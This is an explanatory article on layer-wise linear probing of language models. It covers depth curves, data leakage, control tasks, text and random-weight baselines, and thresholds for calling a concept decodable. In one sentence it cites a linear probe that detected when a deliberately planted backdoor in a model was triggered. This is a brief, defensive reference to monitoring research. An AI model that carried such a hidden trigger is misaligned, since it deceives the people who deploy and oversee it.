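# Layer-wise probe accuracy in large language models: defining where a concept has formed and summarising across layers

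## What a depth curve of probe accuracy shows

Layer-wise probing tests at which layers of a neural network a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover some piece of information from the network's internal state. Researchers choose a label, such as whether a sentence is true, and run labelled sentences through a language model. They save the internal state at every layer and train a probe on each to predict the label. A depth curve plots the probes' accuracy against the layer.

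Our running example is a dataset that Marks and Tegmark (2023) built for *The Geometry of Truth*. It contains sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true ("The city of Toronto is in Canada") and some false ("The city of Chicago is in Canada").

### The residual stream and the hidden state

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

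$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. $h'_\ell$ is the state between the two steps, and the formula leaves out normalisation. The running vector is usually called the residual stream, a framing that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

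The hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ is the value of the residual stream there. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it is a list of 4,096 numbers. Every token has its own hidden state at every layer, so a researcher has to pick a position as well as a layer. Marks and Tegmark mostly used the full stop at the end of the sentence. When they used the last word instead, the hidden states sometimes differed mainly according to what that word was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

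The choice of token position also affects the shape of the curve. Before the first layer, the vector at the full stop is the embedding of a full stop, which is the same for every sentence (apart from information about position), so a probe there can do no better than chance. In later layers, attention must have carried any information the probe finds at the full stop from the city and the country.

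Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. So a label that is decodable at layer 10 will tend to be decodable at layer 11 too, even if layer 11 does nothing with it. But *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University page, stresses that although each layer's update is added to the stream, the update itself is a non-linear function of the state before it. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept keeps the same direction from one layer to the next, which is one reason to train a new probe at each layer.

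Gemma-2B has 18 layers and LLaMA-2-13B has 40, so layer 12 is two thirds of the way through Gemma-2B but less than a third of the way through LLaMA-2-13B. Researchers who compare models therefore often use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers.

### The probe and its score

For a yes/no label the probe is usually logistic regression:

$$\hat{p}_\ell(x) = \sigma(w_\ell^\top h_\ell(x) + b_\ell)$$

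The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$, leaving the language model unchanged. If the layer-15 probe gives the Toronto sentence a score of 0.8, it predicts "true" because the score is above 0.5.

Raw accuracy is the share of held-out sentences, those not used to train the probe, that the probe classifies correctly. If it classifies 180 of 200 new city statements correctly, its accuracy is 0.90. Accuracy on the training sentences would be nearly uninformative, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on a few hundred sentences, including random ones.

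The chance level is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the hidden state. It is 0.50 if half the city statements are true. If 70% of them are true, it is 0.70, because always answering "true" would be right 70% of the time. It also depends on the number of classes. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models' failures on medical questions, a classifier sorted failures of Llama-3.1-8B into three kinds with 51.5% accuracy, against 34.6% for a random control. That is a real signal, but the same accuracy on a balanced true/false label would be barely above chance.

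AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 regardless of class balance, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose the probe scores the true Toronto sentence at 0.8 and the false Chicago sentence at 0.6. Accuracy counts the Chicago sentence as an error because 0.6 is above the cut-off, but AUROC counts the pair as correct because the true sentence scored higher. The accuracy and AUROC curves for the same concept can therefore rise at somewhat different layers.

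### The usual shapes

Layer-wise linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They probed image classifiers. In ResNet-50, the probes' error in predicting the image category fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer probed, with almost no increases between layers.

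Probe accuracy can rise with depth even though processing an image cannot add information about what is in it. Alain and Bengio argued that this happens because deeper layers lay out the information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. In a transformer, accuracy can also rise because attention brings in information from other token positions, so the information at one position can grow even though the total information about the input cannot. Over the next few years, researchers applied the method widely to language, testing whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a given layer.

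Curves from language models often do not keep rising to the end. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained one logistic-regression probe per layer on nine open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and nine datasets with yes/no labels. They found several shapes:

- On CommonClaim (assorted factual claims) and HateEval (hate speech), the curve levels off in the early layers.
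- On the city statements, accuracy climbs steeply and then stays close to perfect. Sentiment and sarcasm datasets also show a rise, with the curve settling at intermediate depth.
- On StrategyQA and Coinflip, which call for some reasoning, accuracy rises and then falls, with the peak in the middle layers. StrategyQA never gets reliably above 0.7.

Probe accuracy can plateau early because the words of the input already reveal the label. A rise and fall across layers is harder to explain this way. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also found this pattern when they probed for whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle of the model and then declined.

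The broadest recent evidence on middle layers is from Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, who used every layer's output as a text embedding on 32 benchmark tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The improvement ranged from 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. One plausible reason is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, which the tasks don't require. Among image models, four vision transformers improved up to the last layer, while one that predicts image patches in sequence, as a language model predicts tokens, peaked in the middle. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of sequential training drives the pattern. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but a single sequential image model is weak evidence for it.

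The middle layers are not always the best. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran tasks from the same benchmark on newer models. Performance on classification-style tasks improved up to 40% of relative depth, fell between 40% and 60%, and then recovered, typically peaking in the last few layers. Reranking tasks gave a roughly flat curve, so an average over many tasks can hide differences in shape. In both studies, the final layer is not reliably the best. The location of the best layer differs between them, possibly because the models differ, but neither study settles this.

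### Decodable, represented, used

High held-out accuracy at layer 12 establishes that the label is decodable there, meaning that some linear function of the hidden state predicts it on new examples from the same dataset. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier working from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous true and false statements, after some pre-processing, and infers that the model is already determining truth at that depth. That inference also requires that the model represents truth at layer 12 and uses the representation, neither of which a depth curve measures.

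Saying that a model represents a concept at a layer means that the hidden state carries the concept itself, rather than something that correlates with it in one dataset. For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. A probe that detected only how likely the text is would therefore do well on these statements, but it would do badly on the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), where the correlation is −0.63.

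They also looked at how the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B separate true from false at different depths. In early layers, the plain and negated statements separate in opposite directions. Further up, the two directions are at right angles, and in later layers they line up. A depth curve for the plain statements alone could stay high across all these layers without showing that what the probe picks up has changed. The obvious remedy is to test each probe on differently worded statements, which gives much better evidence that the model represents the concept than a few more points of accuracy.

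Probe accuracy can rise with depth even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed a randomly initialised network on handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its layers.

Information may also be present in a form that a linear probe misses, so low accuracy does not prove that it is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. But in the medical study, the best non-linear probe raised the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct only from 0.720 to 0.734, so the linear probe missed very little that the other probes could find.

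Testing whether the model uses the concept requires an intervention, because the question is causal. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt ending with the true Toronto statement and saved its hidden states. They then ran it on the false Chicago version, replacing one hidden state at a time with its saved counterpart, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Only a few groups of hidden states had much effect. One group covered the end of the statement and its punctuation, so they probed there.

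A depth curve can fail to show where an intervention has the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. Probe accuracy was 1.000 at all 32 layers, so the curve could not identify layer 5, where the effect of intervening was concentrated and largest. Such results are unsurprising because the residual stream is additive, so later layers can carry information that nothing downstream uses. Lad and colleagues report a milder gap. At the depth where their word-meaning probe peaked, the next-token prediction extracted from the hidden state was still very uncertain. They take this to suggest that the model has the features by then but is not yet using them to predict.

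Intervention results can also be misleading. If erasing a concept from one layer changes nothing, the model may still depend on a redundant copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. Showing that a model doesn't use a concept is therefore about as hard as showing that it does.

Decodability is enough for some purposes. An alarm that warns when a model is about to misbehave needs a reliable signal, but not an account of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite a linear detector that identified when a model's deliberately planted backdoor had been triggered, with an AUROC of over 99%. Researchers also use probe scores to shortlist layers for later interventions, a practice that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes as common. The Chameleon result shows that this shortlist can be useless when the curve is flat.

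### From a curve to a claim

Even someone who claims only that a concept is decodable has to decide which layers count as the formed region, the range in which it is decodable. Judging this range by eye is unreliable. Jin and colleagues describe their curves for the city statements in one passage as rising sharply at lower layers, but in another they list the same dataset among those that models suddenly grasp at intermediate layers. A stated rule, usually a minimum accuracy, removes the ambiguity, but the range then depends on the rule as well as the model.

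When probes at thirty-two layers of one model all score above chance, they provide less evidence than thirty-two independent results would. Each hidden state is the previous one plus an update, and the probes are normally tested on the same held-out sentences, so a set of sentences that happens to be easy to classify can raise accuracy at many layers at once.

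## Producing a curve: data splits, layer numbering and baselines

A researcher has to make several choices before training any probe and keep them the same at every layer, because a choice that varies with depth adds its own rises and dips to the curve.

### Position, pooling and items

The probe can read the hidden state of one token, usually the last, or the average over all tokens (mean pooling). A probe that reads only one token can miss information that is available from the whole sequence. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions while it was still writing out its reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85% accuracy, while a probe that learned how much weight to give each token reached 87.98%.

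The choice of tokens matters when averaging. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten emotions and left out padding and the marker that opens every text. That marker has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its hidden state is the same for every input. Software can also insert the marker twice. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reported this error in a pipeline for Mistral-7B, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.534, about chance. Fixing the error changed both the selected layer and the score.

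Every layer should also get the same training and test items. This requires no extra passes through the model, because a single pass produces the hidden states of all layers. With 200 test sentences and an accuracy near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.03. If two layers had different test sentences, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 0.04, so a five-point rise could come entirely from the change in sentences.

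### Splitting by item, not by row

The rows of a probing dataset are often related. Several may come from one question, or two may be versions of the same sentence. If related rows end up in both the training and test sets, which is called leakage, test accuracy no longer measures how well the probe does on new material.

NQ-Swap is a question-answering dataset that replaces the correct answer in each passage with another name of the same kind, so that the passage contradicts what a language model has memorised. Each example has two versions, one with the conflict and one without. Yen trained probes on 852 hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell the versions apart. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a random split of the rows, far below the chance level of 0.50, and 0.56 when both versions of each example were on the same side of the split.

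A probe that is wrong three times out of four has learned something, since reversing its answers would make it right three times out of four. Suppose the city dataset contains both "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Peru", with the true sentence in the training set and the false one in the test set. The two sentences share almost every word, so their hidden states are close together at an early layer. The probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, so it can fit the true sentence using whatever is distinctive about sentences on Toronto. It then scores the false sentence as true too. The same mistake recurs across the dataset when other pairs with opposite labels are split this way.

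Let $q$ be the share of test rows whose partner is in the training set, $c$ the share of those rows to which the probe gives the partner's label, and $a$ the accuracy on the remaining rows. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = q(1-c) + (1-q)a$$

For example, if 80% of rows are in the training set, $q$ is about 0.8. If $a$ is 0.56, an accuracy of 0.244 then means that the probe copied the partner's label about 83% of the time.

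This leakage probably lowers accuracy less in deeper layers, where the difference between the two versions is easier to read. Yen's best layer reached about 0.88 with the split by example. If that is right, the leakage lowers the early part of the curve and makes the rise look later and steeper than it is. Leakage between rows with the same label, such as two paraphrases of one true statement, raises accuracy instead. It would be harder to notice, because an inflated 0.85 looks like a good result, whereas 0.244 is obviously a sign of a problem.

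The remedy is to assign each group entirely to one side of the split. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which studies the steps in models' written reasoning, keeps all the steps from one question together. For the city statements, all sentences about Toronto should stay together.

### Fitting the probe

Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights (regularisation), and researchers must choose its strength. Choosing the value with the best test accuracy would make the test score too high. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) uses nested cross-validation because it has only 100 prompts for hidden states of 8,192 numbers. An outer loop divides the prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn, and an inner loop chooses the penalty strength using only the other four.

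Anything else the researcher estimates from the data should also come from the training set alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, fits the steps that rescale and compress the hidden states on training data only. Bollepally and colleagues chose both the penalty and the best layer by cross-validation within the training set, then used the test set once. Layer 11 scored highest in cross-validation, at 65.6%, and scored 63.6% on the test set. A small drop is normal when the best score from 29 comparisons is partly due to luck, although a two-point difference is also within sampling error for 800 test items.

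Raw accuracy is easiest to read when the classes are the same size, as in Bollepally and colleagues' set of 400 texts for each emotion. With unequal classes, such as Jalal-Kamali's 42 and 58 prompts, always guessing the larger class would give a raw accuracy of 0.58. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) brings this baseline back to 0.50 for a yes/no label.

### Numbering the layers

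"Layer 8" can refer to the output of either the eighth or the ninth transformer layer. In the list of hidden states that the Hugging Face library returns, index 0 is the embedding output, so index 8 is the output of the eighth layer. If researchers instead attach recording hooks to the layers, as in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), index 0 is the output of the first layer and index 8 is the output of the ninth.

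Whether layer 0 means the embedding output or the first layer's output shifts an onset by one layer, which is less than 4% of relative depth in a 28-layer model. The difference matters more at the start of the curve, because the first layer's output has been through one attention step and the embedding output has not. Readers can't interpret a report of "high accuracy at layer 0" unless they know which output it refers to.

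Yen found that the library version in use replaced the last entry in the list of hidden states with the state after the model's final normalisation step. The average length of the hidden-state vector fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, so the last point on the curve was not on the same scale as the others.

Probing every layer is best. Jalal-Kamali probed every fourth layer of an 80-layer model, so the start of a plateau is known only to within four layers. Skipping layers is riskier when the probe was trained on a different dataset. Yen applied probes trained on NQ-Swap to claims that a model had extracted from biographies, and in one comparison the AUROC was 0.60 at layer 18, 0.91 at layer 19 and 0.63 at layer 20. Probes trained on the claims themselves scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer.

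### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest baseline is to shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again. If the probe still beats chance, the procedure is flawed, perhaps because the researcher tuned something on the test data or misjudged the chance level. Bollepally and colleagues got 10.6% with shuffled labels, against a chance level of 10%.

Repeating the shuffle shows how much scores vary when there is nothing to find. Jalal-Kamali shuffled 200 times per layer, and from layer 16 onward the real probe beat every shuffled run. The p-value is then $1/(200+1)$, or about 0.005. (Judging a whole curve this way requires the same shuffle at every layer, a null curve.)

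Shuffling labels can miss leakage, though. If the NQ-Swap labels are shuffled row by row, partners no longer always have opposite labels, so copying the partner's label is right about half the time and accuracy returns to 0.50. The shuffled run would appear normal even though leakage had badly distorted the real one. For paired data, it is better to swap labels within pairs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a probe may succeed by memorising words. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as noun or verb. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "dog" draws tag 17, it has tag 17 in every training and test sentence. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They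 define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved much more of its accuracy by memorising.

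Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it there. Accuracy in the early part of a depth curve may be high for the same reason.

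Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which makes it sound like shuffling the labels. Unlike a control task, a shuffle leaves nothing to carry over from training to test, so every probe should score at chance, however powerful it is. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for abstract concepts such as ambition. When they randomised the training labels, accuracy fell to around 50%. They take this, together with similar checks, to demonstrate that the probes are not learning the concepts themselves. The shuffle can't show that, because a very flexible probe would also have fallen to 50%.

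A control task for whole sentences needs some unit that recurs across them. With the city statements, a researcher could give each country a random label and test the probe on new sentences about the same countries.

Control tasks have critics. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. If the aim is to measure how much information the hidden state holds about a label, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They propose to measure what the hidden state adds to a simpler baseline:

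$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $T$ is the label, $R$ is the hidden state and $c(R)$ is a reduced version of $R$, such as one that keeps only the word's identity. For part-of-speech tags, they found that BERT, an early transformer, contained more information than a word-only baseline in only five of eleven languages. They also point out that the model's states can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does.

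This is a serious objection to reading probe accuracy as an amount of information. It matters less for a depth curve from linear probes, which measures how easily a simple classifier can recover the label. It is also a reason to include baselines that use only the words as input.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, although other tests suggested that it was the probe least able to learn tasks by itself. The hidden state may still be useful for a control task with random tags, since the state may well encode which word it belongs to. However, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports that selectivity and the measure of Pimentel and colleagues largely agree in practice for part-of-speech tags in three languages. For a linear probe, selectivity seems most useful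 as a check on whether word identity explains a difference between layers.

### What the words give away

A surface baseline is a classifier whose only input is the text. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts, scaled up for words that are rare in the dataset, and the regression learns one weight per word. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the language model has computed anything.

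Bollepally and colleagues report the whole set of comparisons for their ten emotions:

| Classifier | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the embedding output | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF on the text | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The layer 11 probe scores 54 points above chance but only 9 points above the word-count baseline, so counting words recovers more than four fifths of the apparent signal. The embedding-level probe does as well as TF-IDF because averaging token embeddings is much like counting words. The gain from using hidden states also depends on which emotions are being distinguished. For "devastated" against "sad", accuracy was 75.5% with hidden states and 66.7% with the text, but for "afraid" against "terrified" the text did slightly better.

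A weak text classifier makes any probe look good by comparison, so the baseline should be a strong one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares four text-only classifiers for unsafe prompts, which use single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The character classifier was the strongest. The number of training examples matters too. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. The text classifier should therefore have the same training items and split as the probe.

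The margin by which a probe must beat its baselines is a matter of convention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence only if it beats both the majority class and the text classifier, and reports the margin at the curve's peak. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires a margin of 10 points for one of its datasets. The margin at the peak somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the peak is the best score from many layers, while the text classifier has only one score.

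### Untrained networks and smaller models

A text classifier adds up separate word weights, so it can't test whether the architecture alone makes a label easier to read. To test this, researchers run the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences better than chance. Random layers scramble the input but don't erase it, so a probe can still detect which words it contained.

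The size of this effect varies. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe still reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tags, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer added almost nothing, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6 for the untrained network.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a larger gap between trained and random weights for a related method that looks for features in individual dimensions of the hidden state. Across three recent models, scores were 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones, where 0.50 is chance. The random-weight scores were above chance because similarities between input embeddings persist through the random layers.

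A random baseline is easier to interpret if the paper states which weights were random. If the embeddings are random too, the comparison covers everything the model learned in training. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them isolates what those layers learned.

Some labels describe the model's own behaviour, and these need another baseline. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 prompts that conflict mildly with common values, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. A panel of language models labelled the responses: 42 asked for clarification and 58 did not. The probe's task was to predict from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to respond, whether it would ask for clarification.

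The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The probe may be detecting the model's coming decision, or it may be detecting that some prompts are more ambiguous, which any competent reader would notice. To separate these explanations, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that was given the same prompts but had not produced the responses. That probe reached 0.72 at the deepest layer probed.

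That leaves a margin of about 14 points for the large model's plateau. Jalal-Kamali cautions that part of this margin may come from the larger model extracting more detail from the prompt, so the small model's accuracy is only a minimum for how much can be predicted from the prompt alone. Every probed layer from 4 onward beat the shuffled-label baseline, but at layer 20 the 70B model was only two points ahead of the 1B model, so evidence of something specific to the large model's behaviour appears only between layers 20 and 36.

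Interventions gave stronger support than the margin did. Pushing the hidden state at layer 40 along the direction that separates the two groups moved the rate of clarifying questions from 0% at one extreme to 86% at the other.

### High accuracy at an early layer

Abdelwahab and colleagues' probe for ambition in Llama-3-8B shows what a high score at an early layer may reflect. They used sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two texts from each, one expressing ambition and one not. They checked the labels with a prompted classifier and kept only pairs in which the two labels differed. This gave 11,854 examples, which they split 70/10/20 into training, validation and test sets. At each layer they trained five probes with different random seeds and averaged the results.

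The probes reached 87% on the averaged token embeddings at layer 0, before any transformer layer had run. They were close to 50% on the last token at layer 0, as expected before any attention step. Leakage is unlikely to explain the 87%, since splitting up pairs with opposite labels would tend to lower accuracy. The probes can evidently predict the label from the words alone, because the two texts were matched in structure but not in vocabulary. A text about ambition, for example, will tend to mention aims and achievements.

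The last-token curve looks different. It jumps from about 50% at layer 0 to 81% at layer 1, and reaches 91% at layer 15. Averaging the embeddings already gives 87%, so the early jump may show only that attention has brought information about the other words to the last position, not that the concept forms in the first layer. Even at layer 15, the last-token probe is just four points better than the averaged embeddings.

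Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the model does more than collect words, and test this on longer texts. With the help of a language model, they wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences, with ambition present in only two sentences of each. At layer 13, the last-token probe rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell again afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all tokens did not. But the running average also used layer-13 states, and it failed because the other 30 sentences diluted those two. A word-based classifier given one sentence at a time might have tracked the stories just as well, so running one would be a more direct test.

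High raw accuracy at an early layer shows that a linear probe can read the label there, often because the words alone predict it. This does not show that the model has formed the concept by that layer. A text baseline that matches the probe's accuracy does not show that the model lacks the concept either, because even a model that represented the concept perfectly would give the same probe score on a dataset where the words are enough to predict the label.

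A probe's score at an early layer is more informative when individual words don't predict the label. Suppose every city and every country in the city dataset appears equally often in true and false statements. No single word then favours either label, so a classifier that adds up word weights or uses an averaged embedding can do no better than chance. If a probe still reached 0.87 at layer 2 on cities absent from its training set, the network would need to have combined the city with the country by then.

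## Choosing the accuracy level that counts as decodable

To turn a depth curve into a range of layers, the researcher sets a level, the accuracy a layer must reach for the concept to count as decodable there. The level can be a fixed number, a value just above chance, a share of the curve's peak or of its rise, or a margin over a classifier that uses only the words. The following curve is an invented example for a 16-layer model, tested at every layer on the same 200 statements, half of them true.

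| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Depending on the level, the formed region is anything from the whole network to three layers. (The text classifier's accuracy of 0.65 is invented too.)

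| How the level is set | Level | Layers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance plus sampling error, one layer | 0.56 | 1–16 |
| Chance plus sampling error, corrected for 16 layers | 0.60 | 3–16 |
| Fixed value | 0.65 | 4–16 |
| Fixed value | 0.70 | 5 and 7–16 |
| Text classifier (0.65) plus 10 points | 0.75 | 8–15 |
| Fixed value | 0.80 | 8–14 |
| 90% of the peak | 0.801 | 8–14 |
| 90% of the gain over the first layer | 0.857 | 9–13 |
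| 95% of the peak's gain over chance | 0.871 | 10–12 |

### A fixed value

With a fixed level $c$, layer $\ell$ passes if $M_\ell \ge c$, where $M_\ell$ is the raw probe accuracy at that layer. Jin and colleagues used $c = 0.7$ in their study of nine models (two Gemma, two LLaMA-2 and five Qwen) and nine datasets. Three datasets test facts, four test emotion or tone (such as film reviews and sarcastic headlines) and two test reasoning. They trained each probe on 80% of the items and tested it on the other 20%. They treated 0.7 as the mark of effective comprehension, but reaching it can only show that a concept is decodable.

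StrategyQA is the dataset that fails this level most instructively. It contains 2,290 yes/no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning. Accuracy does not reliably settle above 0.7, as the scores at six depths in Jin and colleagues' appendix show for four of the models:

| Model | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.570 | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.631 | 0.595 |
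| Qwen-7B | 0.540 | 0.590 | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.678 | 0.676 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.519 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.733 | 0.675 | 0.604 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.567 | 0.676 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.693 |

Three of these four models pass 0.7 somewhere in the middle layers and then fall below it again. Qwen-7B passes by one or two of about 460 test questions, which is far too few to tell it apart from a model that stays below 0.7.

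A fixed value helps because anyone can check it and a researcher can choose it before seeing any results. Sometimes the intended use determines the level. If an alarm is useful only when it is right at least nine times out of ten, the level is 0.90, regardless of how accuracy varies across layers.

The main weakness is that the same accuracy means different things on different datasets. On CommonClaim, the assorted factual claims, LLaMA-13B already passes at its first layer with an accuracy of 0.741, but its F1 score there is 0.034. F1 combines the share of positive items that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, so a score this low means that the probe finds almost none of the positive items. It must be giving nearly every statement the more common label, which would be right about 74% of the time.

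Gemma-2B, by contrast, does not reach 0.7 on CommonClaim, with an accuracy of 0.582 at the first layer and 0.647 at the last. The first-layer AUROCs are similar, at 0.620 for LLaMA-13B and 0.610 for Gemma-2B, which suggests that the gap in accuracy does not reflect a difference between the models. The most likely explanation is that the Gemma-2B run used balanced classes, since its F1 is close to its accuracy. A level of 0.7 would then be 20 points above chance for Gemma-2B but below chance for LLaMA-13B.

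Balancing the classes doesn't fix every problem with a fixed accuracy level. On the hate-speech dataset HateEval, first-layer accuracy is roughly 0.72 to 0.79 across the models, and F1 is about as high, so class imbalance isn't the reason. Hateful posts contain distinctive words, which can make them easy to classify at the first layer, and a fixed level doesn't account for this.

### Chance plus sampling error

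A researcher who only wants to know whether there is any signal can set the level just above what guessing would produce:

$$c = p_0 + z\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance level, $n$ is the number of test items and $z$ sets how often a probe with no signal may pass. For 200 balanced items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 0.035. Allowing a 5% error rate gives $z = 1.645$ and a level of about 0.56. (An exact calculation requires 113 correct answers out of 200, so the first layer of the invented curve, with 112, would just miss.)

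Each of the 32 layers can pass by luck, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of layers, which raises $z$ to 2.95 and the accuracy level to about 0.60. The level is also about 0.60 for 16 layers. Repeated runs with shuffled labels can be used to set the level instead of the formula.

Some studies ignore sampling error when setting the threshold. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), which probes how vision-language models process diagrams, counts probing as successful when accuracy exceeds one divided by the number of classes. With 200 items and two classes, a probe that has learned nothing exceeds 0.50 about 47% of the time. The study also scores each layer by its best accuracy across many input positions. Even if none of the probes has learned anything, the best of them will nearly always be above chance.

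Adding the sampling error fixes this, but the level then measures how much evidence there is for a signal, not how strong the signal is. With 2,000 test items instead of 200, the one-layer level falls from 0.56 to 0.52, so the formed region can grow because the researcher collected more data, even though the model is the same.

In practice, most layers pass, so passing is weak evidence of where a concept forms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes sort questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty, so chance is 16.7%. Accuracy is substantially above chance at the earliest layers, which the paper attributes to wording. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic, 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89%) count as decodable. Similarly, Jalal-Kamali's probes for clarifying questions beat shuffled labels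 from layer 4 of 80.

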